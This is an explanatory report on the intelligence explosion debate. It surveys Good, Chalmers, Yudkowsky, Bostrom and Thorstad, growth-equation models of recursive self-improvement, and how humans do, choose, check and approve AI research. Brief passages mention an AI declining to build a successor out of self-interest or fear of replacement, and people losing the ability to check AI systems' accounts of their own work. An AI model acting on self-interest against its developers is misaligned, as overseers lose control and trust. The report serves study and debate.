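# The intelligence explosion: arguments for and against, and whether humans stay in the loop of AI research

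## What an intelligence explosion is, and what it means to be in the loop

An intelligence explosion is a possible acceleration of progress in artificial intelligence, steep enough to compress years of advances into months or less. AI systems capable of AI research would help build better systems, which would do the research faster, and the cycle would repeat. Researchers and economists disagree about whether this cycle would speed up and how long people would remain a necessary part of it.

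### Good's claim

The name comes from the British statistician I. J. Good, who gave a lecture at IBM in December 1958 that the company printed as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959). On the last page, Good argues that once engineers have a machine that is good enough, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, they can have it design a better one, and "at this point an 'explosion' will clearly occur". Machines would take over all the problems of science and technology, and nobody would need to work. Good thought this might lead to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled matters, so the important thing was to "give them the aim of serving human beings".

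Good also expected the change to be abrupt. He thought a mechanical brain would probably be of little use until it neared a critical size, after which the world would quickly go from having no very good machines to having a great many. He valued simulating intelligence on ordinary computers partly because it would lengthen this transition and give people time to adapt.

Later writers quote the version of the argument in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design even better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", with human intelligence left far behind.

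Part of Good's argument is true by definition, because a machine that beats everyone at every intellectual task also beats everyone at designing machines. His claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow requires a much larger step. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that Good tacitly assumes the process repeats, with AI₁ creating AI₂, which creates AI₃, and so on. The definition doesn't determine how much better AI₃ will be than AI₂, or how long it will take to build. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, the series can continue indefinitely and still slow down. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) make this objection to Good by name in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They argue that even with AI doing all the research, an explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or if the loop hits a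 bottleneck, which is an input that can't be replaced by more of the others. After Good, the philosophers David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom rebuilt the argument and stated more of its premises explicitly.

In his 1959 lecture, Good argued that the trigger would be a machine good enough at designing machines, but in his famous 1965 paper it was a machine that outdoes people at every intellectual activity. Present-day discussion is closer to the lecture, since an AI system might become an excellent AI researcher while remaining worse than people at, say, writing novels.

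Good answered two objections. The engineer B. V. Bowden had said on television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because having children is an easier way to make human brains. Good replied that anyone who could build such a machine could probably build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost, though he didn't explain how he arrived at that figure. The other objection came from a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design its successor for fear of losing its job. Good answered that the machine could instead improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment. He had already suggested this in a 1962 essay, where he also proposed that there should eventually be only one such machine, controlled by the United Nations, because several might come into conflict.

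Good opens the 1965 paper by declaring that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, so he plainly wanted one. He wrote that it would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This condition is demanding because the people in his scenario do not yet know how to control the machine and must learn how from the machine itself. Good thought it more likely than not that this would happen within the twentieth century. That forecast failed, but the reasoning about the loop does not depend on the date.

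### Three meanings of "singularity"

Many writers call the same event "the singularity", a word that has stood for three separate claims.

In *The Six Epochs* (2005), the opening chapter of a book on the singularity, the inventor Ray Kurzweil argues that technology improves exponentially and that the singularity is the steep part of this long curve. He thinks people go wrong by expecting future progress to match the recent pace. He estimates that the rate of progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years' worth of progress at the pace of the year 2000. Growth rates remain finite throughout, though the curve looks vertical to an unaided human observer. On this account, the acceleration has been under way for centuries, so it does not begin when machines start designing machines.

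Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, used "singularity" to mean a limit on prediction. He first used the word in print in 1983 and set the idea out fully in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He described the singularity as the point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He thought it would come from the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, whether in computers, in networks, through links between people and machines, or by improving the brain biologically. Vinge said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He credited Good with capturing "the essence of the runaway" but thought Good had avoided its most disturbing consequence, that a machine that intelligent would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

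Good's intelligence explosion is the claim that intelligence improves technology, which in turn improves intelligence, in a self-reinforcing loop. In a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky distinguished this claim from two others, that technological change follows a predictable trend and that smarter-than-human minds would make the future unpredictable. He observed that the moderate forms of the three claims support one another, while the strong forms conflict. For example, someone who extends the historical trend in computer chips to predict the machines of 2099 must deny both that smarter-than-human minds would make the future unpredictable and that they would speed up chip design.

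This report is about Good's feedback loop, and it uses "intelligence explosion" as Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) do in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, to mean an AI-driven acceleration that packs years of AI progress into months or less. Some economists use a stricter definition. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term for AI capabilities that go to infinity in finite time, a property of certain growth equations that mathematicians call a singularity. If AI made five years of progress in six months and then levelled off, Chan and colleagues would call that an intelligence explosion, but Cunningham and colleagues would not. The looser definition is better for judging what might happen in the world, because an equation that reaches infinity on some date must stop describing reality before then. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field believes the infinity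 would occur.

The mechanism is usually called recursive self-improvement, a term whose definition is even less settled. Researchers at METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that some people apply it to any feedback in which AI helps make better AI. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to produce super-exponential growth, in which the percentage growth rate itself keeps rising, and still others for AI that improves itself with no human help. Ord uses it for everything from a little AI assistance to full automation, whether the gains compound or fizzle out. This broad usage is helpful because it doesn't settle the main question by definition. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a research roadmap for self-improving systems, similarly notes that a system may rewrite its own method of improvement, and get better at improving for a few generations, without sustained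 acceleration.

Cunningham and colleagues call the stronger possibility self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that AI progress would keep speeding up with no growth in human labour, chips or any other outside input.

### One trip round the loop

All this would happen through the ordinary work of an AI company. Suppose a researcher suspects that a new rule for adjusting a model during training would let it learn as much with less computation. An engineer, or an AI agent (a system that carries out many-step tasks on its own), turns the idea into code. The team then trains one miniature model with the new rule and one with the old, and compares the two. Success at this scale is only partial evidence that the rule will work in a large model. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate from very small models, but also that experiments using little computation may reveal little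 about what works in the largest ones.

Ideas that survive go into a large training run, in which chips in a data centre adjust the model's internal numbers to fit an enormous body of data. This can take three months or more. Next, in post-training, developers train the model further, on good examples and on its own graded attempts at problems, until it follows instructions and works usefully as an agent. Evaluators then test what it can do and whether it behaves dangerously. After that, the company's own staff start using it, typically before customers do.

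AI output can enter at almost all of these stages. Agents suggest ideas, run experiments and write code, now including most of the code at the leading companies. During post-training, a model learns from its own successful attempts at mathematics or programming problems. The loop closes when a company uses the new model internally to help develop its successor. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* (2026) quotes a February 2026 announcement in which OpenAI credited its coding agent, Codex, with speeding up the research behind Codex's own rapid improvement.

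Ord calls the duration of one full trip the generation time. It matters as much as the size of each improvement, because a company that doubles its models' research ability every two years is in a very different position from one that does so every two weeks. Long training runs make the generation time longer. Developers can partly avoid them by repeatedly improving the same model in post-training, though Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far that can go.

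### Compute, software and hardware

Computing power, or compute, has three uses in this cycle. Experimental compute runs the trials that test ideas, training compute produces the model, and inference compute runs the finished model, either to answer a customer or to let an agent do research.

Inference compute lets a company run a capable model as a workforce. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about ten trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) a day. In one set of AI research tasks, models produced around 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. At that rate, ten trillion tokens would amount to 20 million researcher-days of output every day. Chan and colleagues say this figure could be ten times too high or too low, and it assumes AI systems that match expert researchers and cost no more to run than today's. Even the low end,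 two million, would far exceed the thousands of human researchers the leading companies employ.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) examines one sceptical argument. Even twenty million AI researchers would have to share the same stock of chips for their experiments. The sceptics say that ideas must eventually be tested in experiments that use a lot of compute, so extra thinking cannot make up for a shortage of chips.

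Progress can come from hardware or software. Hardware advances give developers more chips or better ones. Software advances improve the algorithms, data, code and working methods, and so get more out of existing chips. Researchers measure part of this software progress as algorithmic efficiency, which rises as the compute needed to train a model to a given level falls. Cunningham and colleagues report that between 2019 and 2026 better algorithms cut the compute needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700.

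A company can put a better model to work on research almost at once, whereas better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* splits hardware progress into two loops, designing better chips and producing more of them. It predicts that chip production will be the slowest loop and the last that AI automates, because it requires new factories. A software intelligence explosion is one that better software alone would sustain, with the stock of chips held fixed. It is the fastest route, but also the most vulnerable to the sceptics' argument about experiments.

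### The four human roles

People take part in the cycle by doing the research, choosing what to pursue, checking the results, and approving or stopping the next step.

Doing means writing the code, running the experiments and repairing what breaks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of the company's training jobs. An engineer gave the problem to Claude, Anthropic's AI model, with very little explanation, and in about two hours it traced the crashes to one obscure debugging setting. The company estimates that this would normally have taken two to three days.

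Choosing means deciding which problems are worth working on and what would count as solving them. In April 2026 Anthropic published a project in which Claude agents worked on an open question in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents designed every experiment, but people had picked the question and written the scoring rubric. Good had expected a split of this kind, writing in 1965 that in chess the machine has the advantage in speed and accuracy and the man in imagination. He added that much of what takes imagination for an amateur is routine for a master, which suggests that the division of work between machines and people could change.

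Checking means finding out whether a result is correct. At a software company, an everyday example is code review, in which an engineer reads a proposed change before it is merged into the shared code. As Claude wrote more of Anthropic's code, human review became a bottleneck. An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes too, so AI also does part of the checking.

Approving means deciding whether the next step goes ahead. A manager who reads the safety tests on a new model and refuses to let it run research unattended is using this power, and doesn't need to be able to write the model's code to do so. Chan and colleagues expect an intelligence explosion to involve a series of such decisions, about training and deploying increasingly capable systems, at an unprecedented pace.

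People can leave one of these roles and keep another. In the supervision project, people had stopped doing the research but still chose its goal. A company could also still require a person's approval after people have stopped checking the work. The approver would then depend on AI systems' accounts of their own work. Chan and colleagues warn that people who drop out of the research may lose both the opportunity and the expertise to notice problems.

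People can stay in a role after AI becomes able to fill it. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish automatability, when AI can match human researchers at equal cost, from automation, when it replaces them. Slow adoption or regulation could keep people employed in between. "Humans in the loop" can mean either that research would slow down without them or that they have the authority to halt it. An indispensable researcher may have no say in whether the next training run begins, and the person who approves it may do nothing to speed up the research.

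## The argument from Good to Bostrom, and the philosophers' objections

Set out as numbered premises, Good's 1965 argument runs as follows:

1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine, which surpasses everyone at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine can design a better one than any person could.
3. The better machine can design one that is better still, and so on down the line.
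4. Therefore machine intelligence will explode and leave human intelligence far behind.

The gap is in the third premise, which leaves open how much better each new machine would be and how soon it would arrive. Suppose the first machine improves on its makers by 10 per cent, its successor improves on it by 5 per cent, the next by 2.5 per cent, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, but none is ever more than about 21 per cent better than the original human designers. David Chalmers, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom each tried to supply what Good left out.

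### Chalmers and the proportionality thesis

In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) distinguishes three grades of machine. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He argues that there will be AI within centuries, AI+ within decades of that, and AI++ within decades more, unless there is a "defeater", his term for anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems.

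Chalmers gives two arguments for expecting human-level AI. The first is that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate one closely enough to reproduce human behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should manage it faster. He put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one half, and said he would be surprised to see it within three decades.

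The step from AI to AI+ depends on what he calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but people can't have more intelligent children by getting better at reproducing. Brain simulation has a similar drawback, since beyond a certain point a more faithful copy of a brain is no more intelligent. Machine learning is extendible because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Today's leading systems come from machine learning, which supports this premise.

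Good's gap reappears at the last step, from AI+ to AI++. Chalmers labels the first AI+ as AI₁ and its creator as AI₀, and writes δ for the difference in intelligence between them. A later system counts as the next in the series only if it exceeds its creator's intelligence by at least δ. The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that ever-smaller improvements would converge on a limit, and Chalmers answered in 2012 that his definitions already exclude them. That answers the formal objection, but Chalmers still has to show that each machine would build a successor good enough to count.

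He bases this on the proportionality thesis, the claim that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10 per cent better than the last, 49 generations bring a hundredfold gain. The thesis only has to hold for one kind of AI, and only for long enough to reach superintelligence.

Chalmers offers little evidence for this claim. He observes that a relatively small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person led to a large difference in what they designed, since Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that this is a single observation from the dawn of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries. A sceptic can accept the observation and still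 expect returns to fall later. Thorstad adds that the example confuses intelligence with a talent for design, because many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing intelligent machines.

Chalmers answers the charge of confusion by noting that his argument works without any notion of general intelligence, so long as some capacity is self-amplifying, meaning that more of it brings proportionately more ability to create systems that have it. He suggests programming ability as one such capacity. Thorstad replies that the Turing example still fails, since it isn't obvious that Turing's machines could design anything, or that the gap between Turing and an average person was small. Thorstad is right about the example, but the thesis is easier to test now than it was in 2010, because AI systems write code and run experiments for their successors, and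 researchers can measure how much each new model adds.

Replacing intelligence with programming ability also weakens the conclusion. An explosion in programming would matter to most people only if it raised other abilities too, such as doing science or winning wars, and Chalmers considers it an open question how strong that connection is. The AI researcher François Chollet goes further and denies that a mind can raise its intelligence in isolation from its surroundings. Chalmers also concedes that if the argument succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on a rescaled one, such as a logarithmic measure.

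The defeaters could stop an explosion even if the proportionality thesis is true. Some are circumstances, such as a global war, a technological disaster or a shortage of energy or money. Others are motives. People may decide not to build AI+, or governments may prevent it by law or force. An AI+ might decline to create a successor because its designers made it that way, or because it sees that a successor would not serve its interests. Chalmers thought motives were more likely to prevent an explosion than anything else, including diminishing returns. He added that if the first AI+ strongly wanted to create successors, other people's reluctance might come too late.

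Chalmers answers "how soon?" with an argument from speed, which the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff made in 1985 and Yudkowsky put more briefly in 1996. Suppose designers need two years to double the speed of computers, and the designers are themselves programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year because the designers now think twice as fast, and the one after takes six months. The infinite series of doublings would take four years in total. Chalmers accepts that physics would cut it short. Ord argues that it would probably end when developers can no longer shorten the time each generation takes, which includes physical steps that faster thinking doesn't remove.

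In the 2012 reply, Chalmers said he was mildly disappointed that none of his commentators had concentrated on the proportionality thesis, since his argument might depend largely on it. He also repeated a parody of the argument that a teacher had put to him at Berkeley. In the parody, a superteacher is someone who surpasses every existing teacher at all teaching activities. Teaching teachers is one such activity, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and there would "unquestionably" be a teaching explosion. Chalmers suspects that the parody fails because a teacher who is 10 per cent better doesn't produce pupils who are 10 per cent better at teaching, and because human brains have limited capacity. But the parody has the same form as Good's argument, so that form isn't enough to establish an explosion. Good's argument also needs facts about how AI research responds to better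 researchers.

### Yudkowsky and the returns on reinvestment

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) describes how an AI can use its mental work to make minds that are larger, faster or better designed, which can then do more mental work. He calls the gains from this the returns on cognitive reinvestment, and thinks the main question is whether they are large enough for the process to sustain itself.

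He illustrates the question with the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in December 1942. Physicists describe a chain reaction by k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. If k is below 1, the reaction dies away, and if k is above 1, it grows exponentially. In Enrico Fermi's pile, k reached 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes until the team shut it down. The reaction grew this slowly because it depended on the 0.6 per cent of neutrons that emerge late, from the decay of fission products. If k had been 1.0006 without the late neutrons, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second.

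Yudkowsky's comparison with uranium shows that the size of the return and the delay before it arrives are different quantities, though he doesn't claim that minds behave like uranium. Good's argument includes neither quantity. An AI that had to wait for new chip factories would resemble Fermi's pile, while one that could improve itself at once, by rewriting its own software or taking over more computers, would resemble the faster reaction.

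Returns might be too low to sustain self-improvement. Many problems in computer science require exponentially more computing power for each equal step in performance, so an AI that spends w units of work on improving itself might gain only log(w). If w is 1,000, the gain (using natural logarithms) is about 6.9 units, and reinvesting those 6.9 units raises the gain by less than 0.01. Yudkowsky calls this outcome an intelligence fizzle. If returns were slightly above the break-even point, AI would speed up the world economy's steady exponential growth without breaking away from it. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to the economist Robin Hanson, his opponent in a long debate about how sudden the change would be.

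Yudkowsky defends the explosive case, and his main evidence is human evolution. Evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it took to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. The later step should have taken far longer if better brains became exponentially harder to find. Humans then invented farming, science and computers without being able to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. An AI could use its gains to do the equivalent of both, so Yudkowsky expects its growth to be much steeper than anything in human history.

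The pace at which brains evolved gives some idea of how hard each next step was, because natural selection doesn't get better at designing brains as brains improve. But this works only if selection for intelligence stayed about equally strong throughout, a point that a participant in *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group on Bostrom's book, made against a similar argument. The evolutionary record also stops at human level, so it can't be used to tell how difficulty changes above that level. Yudkowsky calls his short version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified". He doubted that anyone could calculate in advance when AI would become self-sustaining, as Fermi had done for his nuclear pile, and he urged researchers to write down explicit return curves that historical evidence could refute.

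### Bostrom's ratio

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) puts the question as a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the design effort put into improving the system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is the effort needed to raise the system's intelligence by one unit. Bostrom expected optimisation power to rise, first because a promising project attracts more people and money, and later because the system does more of the work. The crossover is his term for the point at which the system contributes most of the effort to improve itself. After that point, as *Superintelligence 6* explains, a smarter machine improves itself more, which makes it smarter still.

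He also gave several reasons for expecting low recalcitrance. If the first human-level AI were a simulated brain, its makers could soon simplify it and run it faster. An AI could read whole libraries, and its owners could buy it more hardware. Researchers might need only one more software insight to reach superintelligence. Or a system's general reasoning might suddenly become good enough for it to take over its own improvement.

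Thorstad finds the simulated brain, the reading and the hardware plausible, but says they justify only a burst of early improvement. The Library of Congress is already part of humanity's collective knowledge and hasn't made humanity superintelligent. He says the single insight and the sudden shift to general reasoning restate the hope of an intelligence explosion without giving evidence for it. Participants in *Superintelligence 6* added that developers would have used up cheap hardware and easily available text on the way to human level. The reply there was that the ability to use a resource can arrive suddenly, since a system that can't read gains nothing from a library. The objection has held up better than the reply, because language models were trained on enormous amounts of text, using very large numbers of chips, while they were still far from human level at most things.

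Even low recalcitrance doesn't guarantee an explosion, because the outcome depends on how recalcitrance changes as the system improves. The rate of improvement is dI/dt = O/R, where I is intelligence, O is optimisation power and R is recalcitrance. If the system does all the work and its effort is proportional to its intelligence, then O = cI for some constant c.

If recalcitrance stays constant at k, then:

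dI/dt = (c/k)I, which gives I = I₀e^(ct/k)

This is exponential growth from a starting level I₀. Every doubling takes the same time, about 0.69k/c, and intelligence never becomes infinite. The speed of growth depends on the constants. Thorstad calculates that a thousandfold increase would take twenty years if intelligence doubled every two years, and almost 350 years if it grew by 2 per cent a year.

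Now let recalcitrance fall as intelligence rises, so that doubling intelligence halves the effort needed for each further unit, R = k/I. Then:

dI/dt = (c/k)I², which gives I = I₀/(1 − t/T), where T = k/(cI₀)

Intelligence has doubled by time T/2, quadrupled by 3T/4 and grown eightfold by 7T/8. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and at time T the equation gives infinity, which is called a finite-time singularity. Mathematicians call this kind of growth hyperbolic.

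In Bostrom's illustration, which Thorstad quotes, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. In the pure version above, the first doubling would take 9 months. It is faster in Bostrom's illustration because people are helping. Their constant effort alone would double the system's intelligence every 18 months, and the system begins by contributing as much effort as they do.

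The two results differ only because one assumes falling recalcitrance. Bostrom supports this assumption by supposing that, historically, a roughly constant effort has doubled a system's capacity every 18 months. Starting from one unit, such a system adds one unit in the first 18 months, two in the next 18 and four in the 18 after that. The effort needed to add a unit therefore halves whenever capacity doubles, as the explosive equation requires. Bostrom thought this rate roughly in line with Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) combined with advances in software.

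Thorstad rejects both parts of the supposition. The effort was not constant, since chip makers needed eighteen times as much research to sustain Moore's law in 2014 as in 1971. Doubling a machine's transistors also doesn't double its intelligence. He concludes that recalcitrance has been rising, and that under Bostrom's own formula progress wouldn't even be exponential.

The growth in effort weakens Bostrom's argument less than Thorstad thinks. The eighteenfold increase is in the effort needed for each *doubling*, whereas Bostrom defines recalcitrance as the effort needed for each *unit*. Doubling every two years would multiply capacity by about three million over those 43 years, so the effort needed for each added unit fell by a factor of more than 100,000. Each doubling took about 14 per cent more effort than the one before. If every doubling of capacity also doubled the research effort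 applied, as Bostrom assumes once machines are the researchers, each doubling would take only 57 per cent as long as the one before, and capacity in his equation would still reach infinity on a fixed date.

Thorstad's point about intelligence is more serious. If each doubling of capacity adds only a fixed amount of research ability, effort eventually grows by less than 14 per cent per doubling, and progress slows. So whether the historical evidence supports Bostrom's singularity depends on how research ability varies with computing capacity, and we can't learn that from the history of Moore's law.

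### Thorstad's case against sustained fast growth

Thorstad's broader case would apply to any argument for an intelligence explosion. He disputes the claim that exponential or hyperbolic growth will continue until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He considers this claim improbable from the start, so only strong evidence could make it credible. Fast growth often levels off. For example, a 1960 model implied that the world's population would become infinite by 2026 if hyperbolic growth continued, but forecasters now expect the population to level off at about 11 billion by 2100.

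In *Rebooting the singularity* (2025), the philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson of Forethought reply by distinguishing a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one. They argue that the weak version has much better support and is nearly as worrying for AI safety. The distinction matters because most of Thorstad's scepticism concerns growth that continues until machines surpass people as people surpass mice. Packing five years of AI progress into six months only requires progress to run ten times faster for half a year.

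Researchers also dispute how improbable the claim is at the outset. Thorstad thinks it should be uncontroversial that the claim is false. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, cites a survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 20 per cent chance of explosive growth two years after high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that outperform people at every task. A poll is weak evidence about growth rates, but it shows that many specialists don't regard the idea as outlandish.

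Thorstad's next reason is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked. The easy fish go first, and soon each catch takes hours and then weeks. Replacing the fishermen with machines doesn't restock the pond. The best reply accepts this and comes from Jaime Sevilla of the research group Epoch AI. In the discussion that followed Harris's *Summary* (2024) of the paper, he pointed out that standard economic models predict hyperbolic growth even with strong diminishing returns, provided that AI can do most useful work and that output can pay for more AI workers. Each worker finds fewer new ideas, but the number of workers grows fast enough to more than make up for it.

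Thorstad responded that he had never called diminishing returns decisive, and that Sevilla was describing an economic singularity, which most economists regard as a fringe idea. His first point is fair. The second doesn't answer the argument, because AI research done by AI is subject to the same condition that research effort must grow faster than the problems get harder. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* sets out this condition for software progress but warns that good estimates are hard to obtain for frontier AI, so the diminishing-returns objection can't be settled without better data.

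The objection from bottlenecks depends on how much of the work can't be sped up, and that share can shrink. Thorstad observes that if nine-tenths of a process can run faster and the remaining tenth can't, the whole can never become more than ten times faster. In general, when a share p can be sped up without limit, the maximum gain is 1/(1 − p), which rules out infinite growth if any fixed share can't be sped up. A bottleneck of one-tenth doesn't rule out five years of progress in six months, which needs exactly a factor of ten, but a bottleneck of one-half would, because it limits the gain to a factor of two.

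Critics in the discussion of Harris's summary argued that researchers work around shortages, for example by developing algorithms that need less data. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) presents an economic model in which bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if the automation of tasks advances fast enough. Whether it will advance that fast is again an empirical question.

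Thorstad also expects physical limits to intervene. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, packing them more densely produces dangerous heat, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. Nobody in this debate denies that physics sets a ceiling, but Chalmers sees little reason to think human intelligence is close to it, since it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach the maximum. A software intelligence explosion would also use existing chips. Thorstad suggests that algorithms may already be near their best achievable performance because people have worked on them for so long. Cunningham and colleagues found that the compute needed to match GPT-2 fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, which is strong evidence that algorithms were not near that limit in 2019 but doesn't show how much they can still improve.

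Thorstad's last reason is that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it, a point Bostrom's history also depended on. He cites research on chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs, in which exponential increases in computing power produced only linear gains in performance. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022. Anyone who thinks intelligence grows as fast as hardware improves has to explain in what sense computers became 33 million times more intelligent, and why intelligence in that sense would make them better at designing AI.

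Part of this evidence depends on the choice of scale, as Chalmers had warned. Chess and Go players use Elo ratings, on which every extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by ten. A linear rise in Elo is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Neither Elo nor the odds of winning is the true measure of intelligence. The argument needs a measure of how much AI research a system can do, which skill at chess doesn't provide.

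Kirk-Giannini gives a different answer in the online discussion of *Rebooting the singularity*. A commenter objected that AI models need exponentially more computation for linear gains in accuracy, so doubling the computation wouldn't double the research. Kirk-Giannini replied that a company could use the extra computation to run more copies, each on a different task. He imagined duplicating Ava, a talented researcher at a leading laboratory. Her copies would start with the same knowledge, but they could retrain and come up with new ideas. A company that hired ordinary engineers instead would have to accept weaker and weaker candidates. He was confident that research effort would grow roughly in proportion to the number of copies.

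The commenter agreed about the first few Avas but expected a company staffed entirely by them to become a "groupthink factory" in which they all had the same blind spots. The commenter added that five runs of a chatbot don't produce ideas five times as good. Both sides are predicting how much extra progress comes from extra copies, and a laboratory could test this by giving the same research programme to ten AI agents and then to a thousand.

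## Which growth equations explode and which do not

The argument over Ava's copies is about the size of one number, the extra progress that extra researchers bring. That number appears in the equations economists use to model recursive self-improvement, many of which reduce to one form:

dA/dt = kA^p

In the equation dA/dt = kA^p, A is the level of AI technology, dA/dt is the speed at which it improves, and k is a constant. The exponent p sets the strength of the feedback. Each time A doubles, it improves 2^p times as fast. Bostrom's exponential case has p = 1 and his hyperbolic case has p = 2.

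### What the exponent does

If p is 0, A rises at a constant speed. If p is between 0 and 1, progress speeds up as A rises, but proportionally less than A does, so the percentage growth rate falls. If p is 1, the percentage growth rate stays constant. If p is above 1, the percentage growth rate keeps rising, and A reaches infinity in a finite time.

Each doubling takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before. In this table the first doubling takes a year in every row.

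| p | Length of each doubling, relative to the last | Time to grow 1,024-fold | Singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1,023 years | none |
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 75 years | none |
| 0.9 | 1.07 | 13.9 years | none |
| 1 | 1 | 10 years | none |
| 1.1 | 0.93 | 7.5 years | after 14.9 years |
| 1.5 | 0.71 | 3.3 years | after 3.4 years |
| 2 | 0.5 | just under 2 years | after 2 years |

The first thousandfold gain takes 13.9 years in the row for 0.9 and 7.5 years in the row for 1.1, though only the second equation has a singularity. Whether an equation has a singularity matters less over a limited stretch of progress than in the long run. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003), the roboticist Hans Moravec shows that any exponent above 1 gives a singularity, but that its date recedes as the exponent approaches 1. With an exponent of 1.01, and time measured so that the exponential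 case is e^t, the curve reaches infinity at t = 100. By t = 10 it has risen about 38,000-fold, compared with about 22,000-fold for the plain exponential.

Some economists have rejected any exponent above 1 because it makes knowledge infinite at a finite date. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, replies that this assumes a simplified model must hold for ever. The equations of gravity also contain singularities, and physicists keep using them because they work well everywhere else. He argues that we should judge a growth model by how well it fits the past and present, and that its singularity probably marks the point where some factor the model omits takes over.

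### From Jones's model to the exponent

To find p for AI research, most recent papers start from a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. λ, which is at most 1, measures how much adding researchers speeds up progress. Researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's work, which economists call stepping on toes. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only 1.52 times as fast. β, which is above 0, measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, which Thorstad compared to fishing in a pond that is never restocked.

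With a fixed number of researchers, p is 1 − β, which is below 1, so growth slows. Jones attributed the long exponential rise in technology to a growing population, which supplied more and more researchers. If their number grows at a steady n per cent a year, A settles into growth of about λn/β per cent a year. So if a technology grows faster than its research workforce over a long period, that suggests λ is larger than β.

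AI changes the equation by making researchers out of software. Let A be algorithmic efficiency and C the compute that a company uses to run AI researchers. If AI does all the research, the workforce is

L = CA

because software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many researchers on the same chips. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ(CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

With the stock of chips fixed, p = 1 + λ − β. This is above 1 exactly when λ is larger than β, that is, when the returns to research, r = λ/β, are above 1. For example, if λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, then p is 1.2 and r is 1.5, and each doubling takes 13 per cent less time than the last. If β is 0.9 instead, p is 0.7 and r is 0.67, and each doubling takes 23 per cent longer.

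The same algebra describes the hyperbolic population growth that Thorstad cited as a warning. The economist Michael Kremer assumed that more people produce more inventions and that better technology feeds more people. Sandberg shows that under these assumptions population growth is proportional to the square of population, so p = 2. Kremer found that population growth rates had risen roughly in proportion to population over a very long period. The pattern ended around 1970, once people no longer responded to better technology by having more children.

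Cunningham and colleagues add together every route by which a higher A affects further progress. In the simplest case, the direct route contributes 1 − β and the route through AI researchers contributes λ, so the total is p. They allow these numbers to change over time. The total could rise above 1 for a while and then fall if people, chips or data became scarce, producing a growth spurt.

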